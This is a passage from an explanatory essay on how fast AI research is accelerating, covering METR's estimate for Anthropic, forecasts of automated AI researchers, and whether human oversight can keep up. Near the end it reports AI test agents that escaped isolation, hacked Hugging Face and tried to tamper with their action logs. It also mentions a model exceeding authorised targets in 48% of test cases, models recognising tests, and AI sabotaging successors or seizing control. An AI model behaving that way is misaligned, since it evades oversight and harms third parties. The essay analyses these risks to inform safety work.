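| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier rate hardly changes, because it is estimated from years of models. The later rate more than doubles when the break comes at Opus 4.6, which leaves only a short period and very few models on the second line. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the tests were too easy for it.

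A single unusually good model can look like an acceleration. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and then one release lands seven points above the trend. Six months after the break, the total gain, including the jump, is 14.5 points, or 29 a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate. If progress then returns to 15 points a year, this factor falls to 1.3 after another year.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview could have been such a case. On Anthropic's index, it looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months, but others thought it was on trend. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter pointed out that both sides were using the same data from Anthropic.

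Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that people who looked only at public models could still have argued for a single jump. Public releases can therefore be a poor guide to the current pace inside a company, where the best systems may already have been doing research for months.

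### Why the factor could be wrong

The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for mistakes in how the index converts scores into ability. The formula assumes a particular spread of easy and hard questions within each test. In the table above, a rise from 88% to 98% counts as ten points of ability, but it should count for more if the last questions are much harder than the formula assumes. Under other reasonable assumptions about that spread, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

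The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a misleading standard for Anthropic's progress. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because that requires knowing how each company prepared its models.

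The acceleration factor depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as on the recent one. If Anthropic's models had really improved by 20 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, the same recent gain of 28.5 points would give a factor of 1.4. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A company recovering from a slow period would show an acceleration even without help from AI.

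The tests also consist mostly of well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that a program or another model can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to "messy", less clearly defined tasks. Epoch AI raised the same doubt about its own finding that several measures of AI progress sped up in 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark.

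Other evidence suggests the acceleration could be larger than 1.9. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and a straight line fitted to the whole year would understate that rise. The index has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. A model that makes one mistake every hour may score almost as well on short tasks as one that makes a mistake every day, but only the second can work unsupervised for an afternoon.

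After weighing this evidence and the evidence Anthropic redacted, most of the METR staff on the project settled on a factor of about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the confidence interval because it allows for errors in the method. Even 1.3 is notable, since METR had expected any large acceleration to need a remarkable increase in other inputs to offset diminishing returns.

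### Anthropic's estimates during 2026

Anthropic had been publishing figures of its own for months, though not always for the same quantity or with the same models:

| When | Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Mythos Preview's system card | 1.9 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint |
| August | Risk Report, public version | significant, but below 2 |
| August | Risk Report, private version | just below 2, and possibly above it |
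| September | Opus 5.5's system card | at least 1.5 |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5's system card | 1.7 |
| November | METR's main analysis | 1.9 |

A system card is a company's description of a new model's abilities and risks. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's system card because METR included newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

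The public and private versions of the August report differ mainly in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it said that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speedup factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches conditions to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

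The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 means little, because an error of half a point a year in the earlier growth rate could move the result from one side of 2 to the other.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even if we were certain that progress had doubled, that would not prove AI was improving itself, because a company can also speed up by hiring better researchers, buying more chips, or fixing problems that had held it back. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In the illustrative figures above, scores rose by 13.5 points a year more than before, so AI would be responsible for about 11 of those points. That contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

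METR confidently rules out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an alternative explanation for the speedup. Compute still contributed to progress, but its contribution was growing at roughly the old rate. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when progress first accelerated in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

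The 80% figure is METR's judgement. Measuring it would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that did not use AI. METR had some evidence from detailed data on where improvements came from, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for choosing 80%.

In October 2026, AI contributed mostly as an assistant. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. Researchers described early signs that it might soon do so. A weak form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build better AI, had therefore probably begun, though AI was not yet doing this without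 people.

### Twelve times as productive

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and those who find AI most useful may be the most likely to reply. Staff also struggle to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, especially if they would never have attempted it. Anthropic's heaviest users of AI had earlier reported a median gain of two times and a mean above three. In discussing those reports, wunan points to a METR trial in which programmers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

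Surveys can also mislead in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

A randomised trial would be more reliable, but running one has become harder. In a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 programmers $50 an hour and randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. Programmers who rely on AI may not submit the tasks they would hate to do by hand, which are probably the ones where AI helps most. The trial would then underestimate how much AI helps.

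The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this means each researcher's output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. For example, if code and everything else a researcher does are equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But Kwa assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles.

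### From faster researchers to faster progress

Programming is only part of research, and research is only part of progress, so a twelvefold gain in personal productivity can coexist with a twofold gain in overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra, whose lifetime anchor appeared earlier, now works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence.

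Cotra's calculation depends on how much progress normally comes from software. If software provides half, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If software normally provides two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for the uncertainty about AI's share.

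Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments are equally important and have an elasticity of 1. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, so AI's help must keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that the current gain in labour may be about tenfold, which she notes is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

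The agreement is weak evidence, because small changes in the inputs produce very different answers. The table shows the results of applying the first two steps of her method to METR's range, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that software normally provides half of progress.

| Overall acceleration | Due to AI alone | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
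| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | about 2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | about 7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | about 18 |

METR's evidence is therefore compatible with researchers working anywhere from two to eighteen times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The staff polls fall within this range, but it is so wide that almost any answer from staff would have done so.

If METR's central figures are right, AI labour is probably a better substitute for compute than the example with an elasticity of 0.5 assumes. In that example, unlimited labour could only double research effort, so AI labour could speed up software progress by 1.5 times but not by 2.6 times. This is only indirect evidence, since it relies on METR's guess about AI's share and on a simple formula for progress.

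### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR looked for anything that might stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, including a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, compute for training or experiments, or data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, and concluded there was a significant risk of further acceleration.

METR has little confidence in this finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and might have changed again if the project had lasted longer. Anthropic redacted much of the detail, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to any of these limits. Bottlenecks are also hard to see in advance. A team that spends most of its time programming may not notice that it is short of chips until AI speeds up the programming.

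The finding also concerns a company that is still buying chips. It implies that a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop Anthropic soon, but not that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, as a software explosion would require.

### Measuring how much research AI does

A company can measure how much of its research its AI carries out, rather than how fast the research progresses. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so a change in how generously they rate it could affect the trend.

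If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time, the rest took as long as before, and the company needed both in the old proportions, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much research. This is well short of the gain that METR's estimate requires. The gap may exist because Claude also speeds up much of the work that people lead, which fits what researchers told METR. The share might still be a useful warning of larger gains. If it reached 90% under the same assumptions, the staff could do ten times as much research.

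In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

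Neither company's measure can be used to confirm the other's, because Anthropic's depends on who leads a piece of work and OpenAI's depends on how long the work would take a person. If most research were not divided into well-defined tasks, a system could pass OpenAI's test while leading very little research. METR's acceleration estimate covers only Anthropic, so it may not hold for its rivals.

### Research without a well-defined answer

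A small independent test gave AI much more responsibility. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The work was unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

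Two questions are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed. The judges knew their subjects exceptionally well, but they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The result is still informative because the agents could build what an experiment needed but did not produce research that experts accepted, and benchmarks tend to measure those two skills together.

Such agents could still make a company faster. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks choosing a question and designing an experiment, five weeks programming, two weeks waiting for results, and one week interpreting them. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten, so the researcher completes projects 1.8 times as fast. An agent left to do the whole project might program just as quickly but choose a poor question or misinterpret the results.

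People can also discard AI's failures. If an agent tries ten ideas overnight and only one is good, an expert who can recognise it in an hour has still gained a lot. This depends on checking being much quicker than doing the work, as it is for the parts of AI research that a computer can score. It is harder to tell whether a surprising result is important, or whether the experiment tested the right question.

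Better models may not require much publishable research, because cleaner training data, faster code and more practice tasks for reinforcement learning can all raise test scores. Many of these jobs are well specified, which is the kind of work AI does best. The index METR used also consists mostly of well-specified tasks, so it probably captures this sort of improvement and misses slower progress in judgement.

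In the same example, even if programming took no time, the researcher would still need five weeks for each project and would work only twice as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to shorten the waiting or take over some of the choosing and interpreting. Kirgis and colleagues found AI weak at research of this kind, but they tested older models than Anthropic's staff were using by October, and METR's interviews suggest that the newer models were beginning to contribute more on their own. Repeating the test with those models, more questions, and judges who do not know which papers AI wrote would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether AI is still weak at this kind of research.

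## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's assessment describes how fast one company was improving its models in autumn 2026. Forecasts of what happens next rely partly on judgment. Most published forecasts give a date when some kind of AI will arrive, not how fast AI will improve afterwards. Suppose one person expects AI to match human researchers in 2045 and far surpass them a month later, while another expects the same two events in 2027 and 2037. The first person predicts a later arrival but a much faster takeoff.

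In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but he gives no numbers for takeoff speed. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows what happens when research has far more talent than compute. He thinks progress could fizzle out or "go vertical".

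### What the dates refer to

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for a date, but it used a stricter definition. AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's date was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. That is 16 years after Alexander's median. AI that failed at a tenth of jobs could meet Alexander's definition but not the institute's, though this may not explain the whole gap because the respondents also differ. AI could take over AI research long before it met either definition, so a date of 2050 isn't a forecast of slow takeoff.

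Other forecasts give dates for much less advanced milestones. Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He thought this would probably happen first with a model well behind the leading ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, though he says he relied mainly on public information. His milestone doesn't specify how much better the successor would be or how long the next one would take.

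Some apparent disagreements about speed are really about the effects of AI on the economy. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Alexander sees only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Both views are compatible with a very fast takeoff inside AI companies.

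### The chance of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) reports the answers of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests) to a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, growing tenfold a year for six years would multiply effective compute by a million, and matching that in two years would take growth of a thousandfold a year.

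| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The forecasts in the first row depend on both the speed of takeoff and its date. The last eligible period starts in January 2027, so someone who expected an extremely fast takeoff in 2030 should have answered close to zero. Experts also thought that a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. If the chance of acceleration is at least 50% once the panel agrees, and 20% overall, then the chance that the panel agrees in time is at most 40%. The experts' low overall figure may therefore reflect doubts about the date as much as doubts about the speed. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical than the experts, even if the panel agreed.

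The two groups disagreed most about consequences. The survey asked about events such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median superforecaster gave each event a less than 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

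The medians are fragile because there were only 18 respondents, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that people had understood the question differently. Its later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled wouldn't settle the question, because that figure covers only one company and uses a different measure and a later baseline. If the industry moved at twice the 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, it would have to reach four times that pace in 2028 to qualify.

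### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and non-profits. The interviewer defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, which then develops better AI even faster, until the process no longer needs people. He asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

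Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But 16 doubted explosive growth to some degree because of technical limits. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers.

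The interviews can't show how fast these researchers expected takeoff to be, because nobody asked them to estimate it in months or years. The definition read to participants also mentioned "explosive growth", while the paper's list of terms uses "exponential growth". In the growth models, the growth rate stays constant in exponential growth and rises only in explosive growth, so a researcher could have agreed with one definition and not the other.

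One company researcher forecast that AI could do a week's work on its own by about May 2027. He assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months and guessed that it needed about five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take 20 months. His forecast doesn't cover how quickly further advances would follow.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers can observe unreleased systems, and one said that people inside had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. But people who already expect automated research are more likely to join these companies, which also want to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Views varied within each group. One professor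 saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. Those who accepted had probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers. The counts also depend on how one classifies an answer. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies increasingly to reserve advanced research systems for internal use, but according to the results, half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly did so. Field identified the themes alone, and Claude, an AI model, sorted people's positions for the charts.

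### The September 2026 paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a stronger public claim than most of those researchers did. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They write that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They also write that preliminary evidence suggests this could cause an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

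They don't give a probability. They call the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Olson (2026), in the Axios report *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, likewise says the authors consider an explosion far from certain. The paper's case for urgent action rests on the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood.

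Their most specific date is mid-2028, when "some tentative extrapolations" of METR's time horizon suggest that AI will have automated AI research projects lasting months. They say the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months at first. The date depends heavily on which rate is used. Going from a 40-hour task to a 500-hour one, or about three months of work, takes 3.6 doublings, which is 11 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, and a company couldn't hand over its projects to a system that failed at half of them.

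The estimate of speed starts from the point where AI does all the research. It uses the growth equation with averages from Ho and Whitfill's study, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next eight bring the total to:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth takes about five weeks.

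However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the things that hold research back. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months. The calculation could also overestimate the time needed, because it starts at today's pace, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect progress to jump as soon as AI takes over the research. It also leaves out limits on compute and data, as the authors say.

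The signatures add less independent support for the growth models than they seem to, since Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper. But they show that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who can see unpublished data, are willing to acknowledge the possibility publicly. Those companies benefit from looking close to a breakthrough, but the paper also recommends mandatory reporting and ways to restrict their research, which would burden them.

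### A forecast that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts a sequence of milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI beats top experts at virtually every task and could do all white-collar work.

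The time between the last two milestones is a forecast of takeoff speed. The date of the first, which doesn't measure takeoff speed, has moved a lot. At the start of 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, citing The Guardian, reported that the group had postponed its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

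Part of that change came from Kokotajlo's judgment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they can:

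| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters shared a model and most of their evidence, but their estimates in the last column differed by 40 years. The result of one of their simpler methods depends heavily on its inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or until May 2028. Starting instead from the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff had reported, with a doubling every three and a half months, gives a date of about the end of May 2027.

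In the same update, the group changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after training. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, though the group's forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. It also graded the AI 2027 scenario and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic overturned the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

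| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growing gain per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

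The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because these methods draw heavily on evidence from one company. The last method also keeps a model that had just failed. Selecting the few simulations that match METR's estimate makes sense if the model is sound and its inputs were wrong. But suppose someone was 90% confident in the model, which gave the new result a 4% chance, and 10% confident in an alternative that gave it a 40% chance. After seeing the result, they should consider the alternative slightly more likely than the model (0.1 × 40% against 0.9 × 4%), and the alternative might imply a quite different takeoff. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

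The November numbers imply a fast takeoff. If, for illustration, the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 70% and the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by then is 50%, the second arrives by that date in five out of seven cases where the first does. This assumes that AI can't dominate experts at everything without first being able to do AI research.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that many forecasters were late to accept what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, there was less new evidence than the sudden shift in November suggests. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could seize control within 6 to 12 months. If world output also began doubling within a year, that would be a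 fast takeoff by Christiano's definition above.

Forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. Mowshowitz calls the prediction clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Past underestimates are therefore a reason to widen a forecast towards faster progress, but not to accept the fastest forecast available.

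### Patel's change of mind

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel stressed how much more data AI needs than people do. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

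The rapid progress in mathematics persuaded Patel as much as the reports from AI companies did. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was claiming that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel concedes Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He answers that AI achieved these results without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is happy with any method that makes training cheaper, even if nobody knows why it works. He thinks someone persistent enough to combine ideas from neighbouring fields could find many such methods.

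One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while a company has to try out a new training method, possibly in a large run. AI might therefore produce promising ideas much faster than the company could test them.

Patel's June and November positions are nevertheless compatible, because a data-hungry learner can still become good at research. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn what a person learns in ten. If a computer can score each attempt in a minute and a company runs 1,000 at a time, the model finishes in ten minutes. It is still a thousand times less data-efficient than the person, but that hardly slows its progress on research tasks of this kind. Patel changed only his view of whether poor data efficiency would keep AI from doing the research.

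Slow feedback in many other jobs could still delay Patel's second step, from automated AI research to expertise in every field. The automated researchers would have to find a way to learn from far fewer examples, build simulations accurate enough to practise in, or wait for AI to gain experience in those jobs. Patel's date of 2030 allows some time for this. For the second step to happen in 2027, the automated researchers would have to solve the problem he described in June almost as soon as they exist.

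## Whether oversight and correction can keep up

On the fastest of these forecasts, less than a year separates AI that can replace human researchers from AI that beats experts at everything. People would have to find and correct the faults of each new system within that time. Correction takes four steps: somebody notices a fault, works out its cause, decides what to do, and makes the change. It fails if the system changes too much before the last step is complete. As a rough condition, correction works if:

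pace of change × time needed to correct < change the correction can survive

A barrier that keeps one model off the internet will probably hold against a successor that is slightly better at hacking, but not against one that is much better. Suppose a company takes 90 days to correct a fault, and its corrections usually still work on the models it has by then. If progress became ten times as fast, the company would have to finish in nine days to be equally safe. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez points out that the problem gets worse with each generation. As AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to check that model before it helps build another.

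Many faults don't need such a fast response. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice for three months, the company can fix it and compensate its customers. The argument is strongest for faults that hinder their own correction. Chan and colleagues worry about misaligned systems that sabotage the training of their successors or escape onto computers their developer doesn't control. Replacing the model would not undo the sabotage, and switching off the developer's machines would not stop the escaped copies.

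AI can also speed up some corrections. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity. Defence is harder in biology because, even if AI could design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

### Raising a child

Parents routinely raise children who become stronger than they are, and sometimes cleverer, without understanding how a brain works. Turing proposed educating a machine like a child, so this might seem a reassuring precedent.

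Parents can correct their children's behavior because children grow slowly. A two-year-old who hits her brother does little damage, and her parents have sixteen years to teach her not to. They can correct her hundreds of times, see which lessons last, and try something else if none do. She is weaker than adults for most of that time, so her parents can usually fix their mistakes. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might go from birth to adult ability in two weeks, almost 800 times as fast as a person. It would go through nearly nine months of development while its supervisors slept for eight hours. If they took three months to correct a fault, the system would have reached adult ability eleven weeks before the correction.

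Parents also know roughly what to expect, because they were children themselves and billions of adults show how children tend to turn out. Most children seem to be born with some capacity for sympathy and a wish for approval, which parents can build on. Nobody has trained an AI system that became more capable than its developers, and developers can't assume that training produces anything like sympathy. Courts and police, run by adults of about the same ability, can also restrain a person who turns out badly. If an AI system were far more capable than people, its only equals might be other AI systems, which would help restrain it only if they didn't share its faults.

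Developers have some advantages over parents. They can put thousands of copies of a model in staged situations, record everything the copies do, and return to an earlier version if a new one is worse. A correction can reach every copy at once, although a fault can too. But these tools take time to use, so the precedent of parents raising children is almost worthless if AI outgrows its supervisors in ten weeks, though it is fairly encouraging if that takes ten years.

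### Learning from weaker systems

The main hope in a gradual takeoff is that weaker systems will show the dangerous faults first, while people can still correct them. One example is an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, which happened while the company was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents, each isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

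OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra came out less than two months after the attack.

This is roughly how learning from mistakes should work. But OpenAI ran the test on its own model, and the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour. A score of 0% also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of getting through 100 attempts without misbehaving. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

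If a brain-like AI takes off as suddenly as Byrnes expects, tests like these are nearly useless as a guide to the AI that matters. Language models are the wrong kind of system to test, because a brain-like AI would not get its habits from imitating human text. Testing early versions of the brain-like AI might not help much either, because they would be too incompetent to carry out a plan against their developers, and a version that could succeed might follow soon afterwards. Byrnes puts the research in between at no more than 30 person-years, which would take a team of 30 a year, or a team of 300 about five weeks if the work divided perfectly.

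Some lessons would still carry over. Developers can isolate test machines properly, keep records that an agent can't alter, and warn victims quickly, no matter how the AI learns. Their knowledge of how one family of models misbehaves is much less likely to carry over.

Gradual progress doesn't completely remove the difficulty. Even with small steps, some system will be the first that could escape for good if it tried, and people can't fully predict what it will do from tests of weaker systems. But if the steps are small, this system will closely resemble others that people have already tested.

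### Reaction times in 2026

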